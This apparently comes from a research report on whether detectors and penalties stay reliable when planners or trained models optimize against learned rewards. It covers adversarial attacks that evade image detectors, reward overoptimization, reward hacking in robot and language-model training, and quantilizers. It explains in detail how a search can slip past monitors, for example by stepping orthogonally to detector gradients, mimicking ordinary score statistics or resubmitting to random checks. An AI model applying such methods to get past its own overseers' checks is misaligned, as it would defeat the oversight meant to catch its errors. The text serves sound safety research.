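Some geometry explains why passing a detector often costs a planner little. Describe a plan by n adjustable numbers, and let the detector compute k features from them. Write v for the gradient of V̂, which lists how fast the predicted value changes with each of the n numbers, and d₁ to d_k for the gradients of the features. A small change δ to the plan alters V̂ by about v·δ and feature i by about dᵢ·δ. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.) The planner can raise its score without changing any feature if some δ satisfies

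v·δ > 0  and  dᵢ·δ = 0 for every i

We can find a free step by splitting v into two parts. One part lies in the span of the feature gradients, meaning it is a sum of multiples of them. The remainder, r, is at right angles to all of them, so a small step along r leaves every feature unchanged. If r is not zero, the step also raises V̂, because v·r equals the squared length of r. So a free step exists unless v lies entirely in the span of the k feature gradients.

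Suppose a plan for the care robot consists of three numbers: the time it spends asking for smiles, the time it spends on ordinary conversation and the brightness of the lamp. The value model's score rises by 2 for each unit of requests and by 1 for each unit of light, which makes smiles easier to see, and conversation makes no difference. This gives v = (2, 0, 1). The detector measures only how much the robot talks, so d = (1, 1, 0). The part of v that lies along d is

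(v·d / d·d) d = (2/2)(1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

and the remainder is r = (1, −1, 1). The robot replaces conversation with requests for smiles and turns up the lamp. Total talking changes by 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while the score rises by 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

| What the detector measures | Best free direction | Gain in score for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 1) | 2.24 |
| Talking | (1, −1, 1) | 1.73 |
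| Talking and light | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 |
| Requests and light | None | 0 |

The last two detectors each measure two features, but only the last one blocks the planner, because the value model's score depends only on requests and light.

Images and realistic plans consist of thousands of numbers, which gives the search much more room to avoid the detector. If all the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, a detector with 50 features would reduce the possible gain on an image of 3,072 numbers by less than 1%. Real gradients are related, and a detector that uses the value model's own features may reduce the gain much more. But most detectors combine their features into a single score, so the planner has only one gradient to avoid. The planner can also let that score rise, as long as it stays below the detector's threshold.

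A planner that maximizes V̂ − λD can keep improving its score through small changes until v, the gradient of V̂, equals λ times the gradient of D. At that point, no small change raises V̂ without also raising D, to first order. The planner doesn't have to calculate any of this to get there.

The argument covers only small changes to the plan. The gradients shift as the plan changes, so the planner may not get far before it runs out of steps that raise the score without triggering the detector. A higher score may also reflect a real improvement, because the geometry doesn't imply that the true value falls. Experiments are needed to determine how far a search can go without triggering the detector and whether it ends in an error.

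### Ten detectors and a search that aims at them

Most of the experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs that a search has altered to make a model err and that often still look ordinary to people. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten recently proposed detectors of such images. They used handwritten digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and they gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector searches only for images that fool the classifier. One with full knowledge searches for images that also pass the detector. One with limited knowledge knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither the detector nor its exact training data.

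Carlini and Wagner measured how much the search had to change an image, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On images of digits, fooling an unprotected classifier took an average change of 2.05.

| Detector | Search ignores the detector | Search aims to pass the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained to recognise altered images | Catch about 98% on digits; on photographs, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always fail; changes about 10% larger on digits, under 5% on photographs |
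| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | Fails; changes 34% larger but still invisible |
| Check for unusual patterns of pixels | Works on digits, finds no difference on photographs | Fails if the search leaves these patterns alone |
| Classifier that uses only the main patterns of pixels | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary image network |
| Check for unusual patterns in inner layers | Catches 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | No aiming needed |
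| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Finds no difference | No aiming needed |
| Density of the classifier's inner features | Works on digits, fails on photographs | Fails on digits; average change 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on photographs | Fails in 98% of cases; average change 3.68 on digits |
| Blurring the image first | Stops 80% of barely successful attacks | Fails with no larger change |

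None of the ten detectors withstood the search. Those that were trained networks did worst, although they had looked nearly perfect on digits when the search did not have to fool them. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising, because a search that can fool one network can also fool two.

The check for unusual pixel patterns worked for the wrong reason. Pixels at the border of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, but an ordinary attack changes them slightly. The detector had in effect learned to check the border, so the search could pass it by changing only other parts of the image. This is an example of the geometric argument, with the border pixels as the detector's features.

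The density detector scores how familiar an image is by estimating how common the image's inner features are among training images with the same label. It failed on photographs even when the search did not try to evade it, because 80% of the altered images scored as more familiar than the originals. A search for a confident wrong answer can apparently produce familiar features as a by-product.

The density detector is the main evidence against a sweeping conclusion, because on digits the search had to alter images by 3.81 on average to pass it. That is almost twice the usual amount, and people begin to notice changes of that size. Dropout, the uncertainty measure in which Gal and Smith found holes, required changes of 3.68. Carlini and Wagner call 3.68 the largest change that any detector required, but their own figure for the density detector is higher. On photographs, dropout made the necessary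 changes about five times larger, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction.

The robot's planner has more freedom than the attacker in one way and less in another. The attacker has to stay close to a given image, so a detector that forces larger changes makes the task harder. The planner can choose any plan, so a detector that only makes it search further may not stop it. But the planner can affect the film only through what the robot does in the room, while the attacker can set every pixel separately. FAR.AI acknowledges that most research on adversarial examples studies settings very different from those that matter for advanced AI. It adds that a system may be safe enough if it makes small mistakes under attack but never catastrophic ones.

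### A detector can pass its tests because the search was poor

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, because the objective they had given the search was hard to optimize. With a better objective, 98% of their attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly reliable.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, investigated how common this problem is. An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. In 2017 almost no one who proposed a defence tested it against such attacks, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and weakened all thirteen with better attacks. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all who replied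 confirmed that the attacks worked.

One detector relied on random noise changing a classifier's scores more for an altered image than for an ordinary one. Its designers had reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that the classifier either labels with unusually high confidence or barely gets wrong, and both are easy to spot. They instead searched for altered images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught only 17% of attacks, and none once the search also accounted for the noise.

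Another of the thirteen defences used random numbers and misjudged even unaltered digits 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could fool it by submitting the same image repeatedly. A robot that replaces or resubmits rejected plans could get one past a similarly random detector without any clever search.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identify a general reason why aimed attacks fail. An attack that optimizes a weighted sum of two goals often does far more than necessary on one and too little on the other. It may produce an image that passes the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly. Their method works on one goal at a time and uses the projection described above to remove the part of each step that would undo progress on the other. They tried it on four detectors that no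 one had yet broken. On the first three in the table below, they also tried a simpler version that alternates between the goals without the projection.

| Detector | Attack success reported earlier | Best success with the new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses that lure the search | 2% | 100% |
| Network that reads inner layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Comparison with a second, transformed classifier | At most 9% | 93% |
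| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

An attack succeeds here if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose and the detector, set to reject 5% of ordinary images, raises no alarm. When Bryniarski and colleagues allowed changes about three times as large, a common limit in this research, all four success rates reached 100%. Even when the detectors were set to reject half of all ordinary images, 62% to 98% of these larger attacks succeeded. Projection sometimes did worse than the simpler version. Against the detector that reads inner layers, it succeeded in 37% of cases with the smaller changes, compared with 83% for the simpler version.

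These results suggest that a detector's success against past attacks is weak evidence that it will withstand a better search. Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. But experts designed the successful attacks by hand after studying each defence, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace this work. A planner that optimizes a penalised score may therefore fail where an expert would succeed. That limitation depends on how capable the planner is, so designers cannot rely on it if they keep improving the planner.

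### Detectors trained on attacks

The detectors whose performance fell least in these tests had been trained on attacks aimed at them. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined trained a separate detector for each class to reject altered images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, better attacks reduced the share of images that the defence handled correctly from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Doubling the length of the search and restarting it ten times reduced these figures by only about one more percentage point, so the researchers doubted that a much better attack existed.

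Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) follow the same approach in *Learning to Verify*. They trained a second network, the verifier, on images that fooled the classifier and were also hard for the verifier itself. The verifier learns to recover the correct label, and the system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. They compared the verifier with four standard detection scores on three sets of images, and aimed a separate attack at each detector. Each detector rejected about 5% of ordinary images.

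| Detector | Share of successful attacks that passed |
|---|---|
| Classifier's highest class probability | 97–99.9% |
| Energy (a score computed from all class scores) | 97–99.9% |
| Distance from a class's typical inner features | 97–100% |
| Small model trained on inner features | 98–100% |
| Verifier trained on attacks | 51–57% |

The four standard scores did worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, given a random attacked image and a random ordinary one, they rated the attacked image as more suspicious in about 3% of cases or fewer, while chance would give 50%. The search had made the attacked images look more normal than ordinary ones. A detector could respond by flagging scores that are too normal, as the typicality test does for density. But the search could then aim for an average score, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched the class scores of ordinary images.

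Training on attacks accounts for nearly all of the verifier's advantage. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left it out, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 passed instead of 54%. The verifier also worked about as well against two search methods not used in training, as long as the limit on changes stayed the same.

The verifier did much worse under another limit. In training, the search could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. In a further test, it could distribute the changes freely, as long as their total length stayed below 3.0. About 95% of these attacks passed the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on the house numbers of SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a limitation across types of change, but the amount of change may matter too. For images of 3,072 numbers, the training limit allows a total length of at most 1.7, so the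 new limit permitted larger changes than any in training. STL-10 photographs normally contain 27,648 numbers, for which the training limit allows up to 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept that size, the new limit was stricter than the training limit on STL-10, where the verifier did better. Both explanations imply that the verifier is reliable only near the attacks it was trained on, and a planner need not stay near them.

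Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed both the verifier and the attacks on it. The thirteen defences had also mostly passed their designers' adaptive tests, so the true share of attacks that can pass the verifier may be higher than 51–57%.

Some detectors hold up better because evading them weakens the attack. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector for adversarial patches, small patterns added to a scene to mislead object-recognition software. When the attacker put more weight on hiding the patch, the attack lost its effect faster than the detector lost its ability to catch it. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports that strongly suppressing the warning signal of a language model monitor also weakened the attack. Both results come from the detectors' own designers. They fit the case in which the geometry leaves no free step, because the detector measures whatever gives the attack its effect. For the care robot,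 the detector would have to measure something that changes in every plan the value model overrates. Looking for requests for smiles wouldn't be enough, since the robot can tell jokes instead.

### Passing a detector that the search has never met

Engineers might keep the detector secret, so that neither the planner nor its training can optimize against it. Carlini and Wagner tested this idea by limiting what the attacker knew. They split the digits' training data in half and trained a classifier with a built-in detector on each half. Then they designed attacks against one classifier and tried them on the other. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for attacks transferred between two unprotected classifiers.

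The more resistant detectors did little better. An attacker could pass the density detector by building a substitute from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, and needed no larger changes than with full knowledge. Against the dropout detector, 90% of attacks carried over to a classifier trained on different data, and 98% did when the changes were 15% larger. Separately trained models evidently had similar weaknesses, much as the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles shared errors.

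In all these tests, attacker and defender used the same method on the same kind of data. Attacks can transfer much less well between systems with different designs. FAR.AI's Go program won 97% of its games against KataGo, but only about 3% against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. But a Go player on FAR.AI's team learned the strategy, adapted it over a few games and frequently beat Leela Zero. A secret detector may therefore stop most plans that exploit another detector, but protect much less if the planner gets a few more attempts.

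FAR.AI recommends several independent helpers of different kinds, so that at least one is likely to raise an alarm when the others fail. It warns that a main system could still combine tricks that work on different helpers. For the care robot, a breathing-rate monitor or a nurse who examines the patient would add more independence than a second network trained on the same films and marks, which would add little.

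The detectors do not transfer so easily. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *GraphRectify* that a detector built on one network's inner features is unreliable on another network, because the two represent images differently. Their method for adapting such a detector to a new network usually did better than training a new detector from scratch, except when data were very scarce. If the hospital upgraded the robot's value model but kept the old detector unchanged, the detector could stop working, while plans that had exploited the old value model might still score highly with the new one.

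## How well do detection signals hold up when systems are optimized against learned rewards?

Training a language model or a robot against a reward model continues for hundreds of steps, whereas an attacker altering an image stops once it fools the classifier. Each training step makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including behaviour that the reward model overrates, even if nobody intends an attack. Developers can keep a warning signal outside the optimization, subtract it from the score as a fixed penalty, or update it while the system trains against it.

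### The standard experiment

Researchers optimize a system against a reward model while tracking a better measure of quality that the optimization doesn't use. This measure, the gold score, may come from a larger reward model, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, from an answer key, or from a simulator's record of what a robot did.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As they optimized harder, the gold score rose and then fell. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

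For best-of-N, the KL divergence has an exact formula. Let u be an answer's rank by score in the base distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For one random answer, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of N answers, u has the density N·u^(N−1), so without ties the KL divergence is

∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log( N u^(N−1) ) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 2.5 nats for 32 candidates, 5.2 for 512 and 8.4 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats, so strong optimization by best-of-N requires very many candidates.

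The rise and fall persists in newer systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model, the training judge, checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses clear language". The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge counted as met. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another company both graded answers to a separate set of questions.

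On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Neither decline was visible in the training reward, which, on questions like those in training, averaged 98% over the last 200 steps of the medical run and 95% in the science run.

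Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the stronger judge could shift its whole curve but could not make it fall while the other curve rises. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes, so they also examined the criteria that the training judge wrongly counted as met and found signs of template-like shortcuts. The peaks may be slightly inflated because each is the best of about 30 measurements, but this is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 20 points.

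Developers can use the stronger judge, which is outside the optimization, as a warning signal and stop training when its score starts to fall. It cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. It also cannot reveal errors that both judges make.

### Checking the highest-scoring answers

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a check that developers can run before they choose N. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at rank u. The average true value of the answer that best-of-N selects is then

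V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

With best-of-N sampling at N = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of the base distribution almost half the time. If 60% of answers are correct in the lower 99% of the ranking but only 20% in the top 1%, a random answer is correct 59.6% of the time, so the low accuracy in the top 1% hardly affects any average over all answers. Best-of-N accuracy, however, falls to 41% at N = 64 and 20% at N = 512.

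Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises throughout, adding candidates always helps on average, and if best-of-N starts to do harm, Q must fall somewhere. Adding one more candidate changes V(N) mainly through the slope of Q near u = N/(N + 1), so where Q falls determines how many candidates it takes for the harm to appear.

Their analysis of error tails agrees with Thomas and Kwa's for independent errors and adds a case in which normally distributed errors are dangerous. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, the highest scores go mostly to bad answers that the reward model happens to overrate, and selecting strongly for score gives worse answers than choosing at random. In one simulation where this kind of selection failed, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of about 83%.

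The warning signal is the tail excess, the average true value of the top-scoring answers minus the average for all answers. If it is negative, the answers the reward model scores highest are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. Calculating it requires labelled outcomes, but only for a sample of candidates. Gui and colleagues tested it on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question, and took the four top-scoring answers as the tail.

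Six of the 65 combinations had a negative tail excess, all in code generation. With one reward model, correctness peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as N exceeded 1, including Nemotron-340B, which reduced it by 7.6 points. On the other four tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following, the top-scoring answers were at least as good as the average.

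Gui and colleagues then used half of the questions to decide whether to cap N and the other half to test the cap. A cap clearly helped in nine of 130 such tests, eight of which involved code. They compared three ways of predicting these nine cases. The figures below give the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where the cap helped above a random one where it did not.

| Predictor | Needs labelled outcomes | Chance of ranking the cases correctly |
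|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 98.3% |
| Ordinary rank accuracy | Yes | 97.2% |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 35.5% |

The difference between the first two is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the tail excess predicts trouble better than ordinary accuracy. The advantage of the tail excess is that it relates directly to N. The only predictor that did not use outcomes did worse than a coin toss, though that figure is imprecise because there were only nine positive cases. The shape of the score distribution alone is not enough to tell whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

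In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the cap improved correctness by 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates, but a rule that selected less aggressively everywhere improved it by as much.

The check covers only values of N up to the sample size. As with the errors that got past the 99% detector, a defect in the top 1 in 100,000 answers hardly affects the result at N = 32 but can affect most choices at N = 100,000. A sample of 32 answers per question could not have ruled out such a defect. Reinforcement learning also changes which answers the model produces, so developers would have to label new samples during training.

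### When success and failure rise together

A gold score that counts only successes can keep rising while a particular failure becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to score how well a robot carries out an instruction. They determined what had happened from the simulator's record, which Robometer did not receive. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one.

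Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points after training on different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

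On a real robot arm, wrong-object failures rose from 8% to 24% after training against Robometer. After training on task completion, they were at 10%. Success rose in both cases.

Robometer had passed the usual test of accuracy, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the robot failed by using the wrong object, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. For all other failures, in most of which the robot made little progress, the figure was about 91%. Wrong-object failures were 17% of all failures, so the overall figure was 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

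Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the optimal policy when training includes a penalty on KL divergence:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ)/β )

Here τ is one complete attempt by the robot, π₀(τ) is its probability before training, r(τ) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so training made both successes and wrong-object failures more common and low-scoring failures less common. This can happen even if Robometer scores the wrong drawer below the right one.

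As optimization gets stronger, the most common outcome among the highest-scoring attempts comes to dominate. When Luo and colleagues trained the robot to choose among 24 fixed patterns of movement, one training method concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-object failures then dominated, and success fell. The decline that a gold score would normally reveal came only at this stage.

A familiarity detector fitted to the robot's initial behaviour would probably not have flagged opening the wrong drawer, because the robot already did this in one attempt out of seven before training. Similarly, the care robot asking for a smile would look ordinary if it had often done so before.

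Developers can use the formula to test a learned reward without a training run. They let the initial robot make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and compare the average scores of the relevant groups. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the team made seven of them before training. The robot cannot exploit the labels because they are not part of the training reward. But somebody has to think of the failure before the test can detect it. In a nursing home, they would have to think to label requested smiles separately from spontaneous ones.

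Luo and colleagues also changed the reward. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, and had Robometer score new images of the scene. Because these images showed the wrongly opened drawer back in its old position, wrong-object failures scored lower. Before training, their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. During training with this reward, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points and success rose by 14.1. This works because the simulator can undo the side effects that had earned the reward, but the care robot has no simulator that can remove a polite smile and show how the patient feels.

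Text reward models have similar weaknesses. In their search, Bukharin and colleagues found highly ranked models that gave high scores to answers with gibberish in the middle. Gui and colleagues cite an evaluation of process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. In that evaluation, fluent but corrupted steps could keep high scores. In both cases, the text kept surface features that usually accompany a good answer, even though its content had become worthless.

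### A fixed penalty for unfamiliar answers

The checks so far need outcomes that somebody has labelled. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid this with a familiarity penalty for best-of-N. They let a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer grade-school mathematics questions. A second network, the predictor, learned to reproduce the features that the reward model computes for these answers in its tenth layer. The predictor should be accurate on typical answers and inaccurate on unusual ones. With P(y) for its prediction and T(y) for the actual features of answer y, the penalised score is

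V̂(y) − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

The method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers encourage a system to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations that such a predictor gets wrong. The predictor reads the answer itself, so it can in principle tell apart two answers with the same reward model features, which a detector that receives only those features cannot do.

Yu and colleagues used the predictor on new grade-school questions (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), without retraining it for the last two. The gold score came from an answer key. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N up to 512 in brackets.

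| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with the penalty kept improving as N grew, but their table shows a loss of 1.5 points after the peak. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model's preferences were evidently so misleading there that giving them any weight reduced accuracy. A designer using the usual combination of reward and penalty would not have known this without the correct answers.

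The result depended on which features the predictor learned to reproduce. When it learned to reproduce the output of a randomly initialised network, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features and 71.2% with no penalty in the same test. Reproducing the features more closely did not improve detection. Final GSM8K accuracy was 78.4% and 80.2% with the predictors that matched the features most closely, and between 81.3% and 82.2% with those that matched them less closely. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor also succeeds on unfamiliar answers, which removes the signal.

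Some of the improvement from the penalty may come from recognising the answer's format rather than bad reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the two. In Yu and colleagues' case study, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer to one question first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required marker before its final number. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues remark that most answers to the easier questions contain the correct result but some don't follow the format, and that the familiarity signal filters those out.

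They also prove that the method works in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of normally distributed numbers, true value depends only on certain familiar combinations of them, and the reward model is exactly right about those. All its errors come from the remaining, unfamiliar directions. The penalised choice then falls short of the best candidate by an amount that does not grow with N. Without the penalty, best-of-N obtains a fixed fraction of the best candidate's expected true value,

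1 / √(1 + ρ²)

where ρ is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. If the two are equal, the fraction is 71% at every N. Since the best candidate's value keeps rising with N, so does the value of the chosen one. The theorem therefore explains how a penalty can help but does not reproduce the decline in the experiment. It also assumes away the care robot's problem, which is an error about something as familiar as a smile.

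The largest gap in the evidence is that Yu and colleagues did not test a model trained against the penalised score. Their candidates came from the unmodified language model, which had not been trained to beat the penalty, and selecting among 512 of them amounts to 5.2 nats. If the model writes an answer that fools both the reward model and the predictor once in 100,000 attempts, a pool of 512 contains one about 0.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such answers common. A training run that shifts the choice of each word by an average of 0.2 nats moves a 100-word answer by 20 nats, and best-of-N would need about 1.3 billion candidates to match that. The image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested had also often worked until a search targeted them specifically.

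### Rewards that change during training

Penalties that hold up under best-of-N can fail once a model trains against them. Coste and colleagues' ensembles, for example, only reduced the decline under reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues tried to make their rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion counted every time. They scored all 16 answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, which kept the scores comparable.

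The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size (parameters) | Medical, full rubric | Medical, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Randomly removing criteria from the rubric helped in five of the six comparisons but did not stop the decline. On science questions, the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. This makes sense because the random rubrics average out to the full one. If a templated answer gets the training judge's approval on most criteria, it still earns a high reward under almost any selection of them. Random removal mainly weakens shortcuts that depend on one or two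 criteria.

When several criteria express the same requirement, a shortcut that exploits it can still earn reward after some of them are removed. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being removed independently, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a whole, which raises the figure to 50%. They report a further improvement in the stronger judge's score.

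Developers who watched only the training reward could not have told which model had learned more shortcuts. For the largest model on medical questions, the average score on the full rubric was 98.0% without random removal and 97.6% with it, although the stronger judge rated the two versions differently on quality.

Another approach gives the reward model information from inside the system it scores. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed that a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing an answer, carry information about human preferences. In the deeper layers, these states were more alike for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels. The researchers therefore added a component that passes the hidden states of the model in training to the reward model. They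 gradually increased the component's influence and updated it after every training step.

The updates use no new human labels. For each question, the procedure treats the answer that the reward model scored highest as better and the one it scored lowest as worse, then trains the reward model to separate them. Another term in the objective widens the differences between scores.

On held-out human preferences, the ordinary reward model chose the preferred answer 72.3% of the time. With the new component, accuracy was 68 to 69% before training and 77 to 79% after. A language model trained with the new reward also did better in comparisons judged by other language models. Its win rate on one conversation benchmark was 38.2%, up from 30.2% with the ordinary reward, and its answers were shorter, so the improvement did not come from longer answers. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states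 with random noise, the win rate was 26.4%.

These results show that hidden states contain useful information about the quality of ordinary answers, but they are weaker evidence about exploitation. If the reward model gives its highest score to an answer it overrates, the update treats that answer as the better one and may raise its score further. The hidden states also come from the system being trained. Because that system receives more reward for answers whose states score well, it could in principle learn to produce states that mislead the reward model. The method adapts the reward but does not signal when the adaptation goes wrong.

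Huang and colleagues found that the language model moved further from its starting point in KL divergence under the new reward than under the ordinary one, yet performed better at the end. They take this as evidence that the model can change more without overoptimization. But they compared finished models without tracking a gold score during training, so the comparison cannot show whether quality had already peaked and begun to fall.

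## Does limiting or redirecting the search keep detection reliable?

A strong search gets past a detector by making very rare plans common. If designers limit how much more likely the search can make any plan, the rate of undetected errors among typical plans also limits how often they can occur during the search.

Let e be the probability of an undetected error under the base distribution, and let B be the set of all plans that would be undetected errors. Suppose the search changes the probability of each plan a from p₀(a) to p(a) and makes no plan more than C times likelier. The probability of an undetected error after the search is then

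p(B) = Σ p(a) ≤ Σ C·p₀(a) = C·e

where both sums run over the plans in B.

The engineers only need evidence that e is small, which they can get by testing typical plans. They don't have to know which plans B contains or how much the value model overrates them. If they check 300,000 plans from the base distribution and find no undetected error, they can be 95% confident that e is at most one in 100,000. Checking that many plans is a lot of work, because someone has to find out how each patient really was. The evidence also applies only to the situation in which they collected it, and e may be much higher if the hospital moves the care robot to a dementia ward.

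Best-of-N has C = N, because the planner can only choose a plan from the N draws. If e is one in 100,000, comparing 1,000 plans leads to an undetected error at most 1% of the time, but comparing 100,000 plans gives no guarantee.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner with this kind of guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her work with the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. If the system maximizes its winnings, it may cause a market crash, because its goal doesn't penalize crashes.

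Taylor's planner, the quantilizer, ranks plans by V̂ and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Each plan in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely and the rest are never chosen, so C = 1/q. With q = 1%, the care robot could generate 1,000 plans by imitating nurses, then carry out one of the ten highest-scoring plans at random.

The table applies this to the earlier 99% detector, where e is one in 100,000, and gives true value in the same units.

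| Top fraction q | Guaranteed limit on undetected errors | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.67 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1.79 |
| 0.001% | None | 0.35 |

In the last row, the top fraction is as small as the share of undetected errors, and these errors make up about 90% of it. The quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-N at C = 1,000 and C = 10,000, where best-of-N reached 1.60 and 1.75. At C = 100,000 the quantilizer does worse, 0.35 against 0.97, because a best-of-N search sometimes draws no undetected errors.

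Taylor's own result covers any hidden cost, meaning harm that the score leaves out. If hidden costs are never negative, the same sum shows that their average after the search is at most C times their average under the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy can have a better guarantee. If a strategy makes one plan much more likely than a quantilizer would, that plan might carry all the hidden cost. For this reason, maximizing the score can be arbitrarily bad when the plans form a continuous range.

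### Long plans and repeated attempts

The guarantee weakens quickly if the planner applies the rule to each step of a plan separately. Every step can multiply a plan's probability by 1/q, so over T steps

C = (1/q)^T

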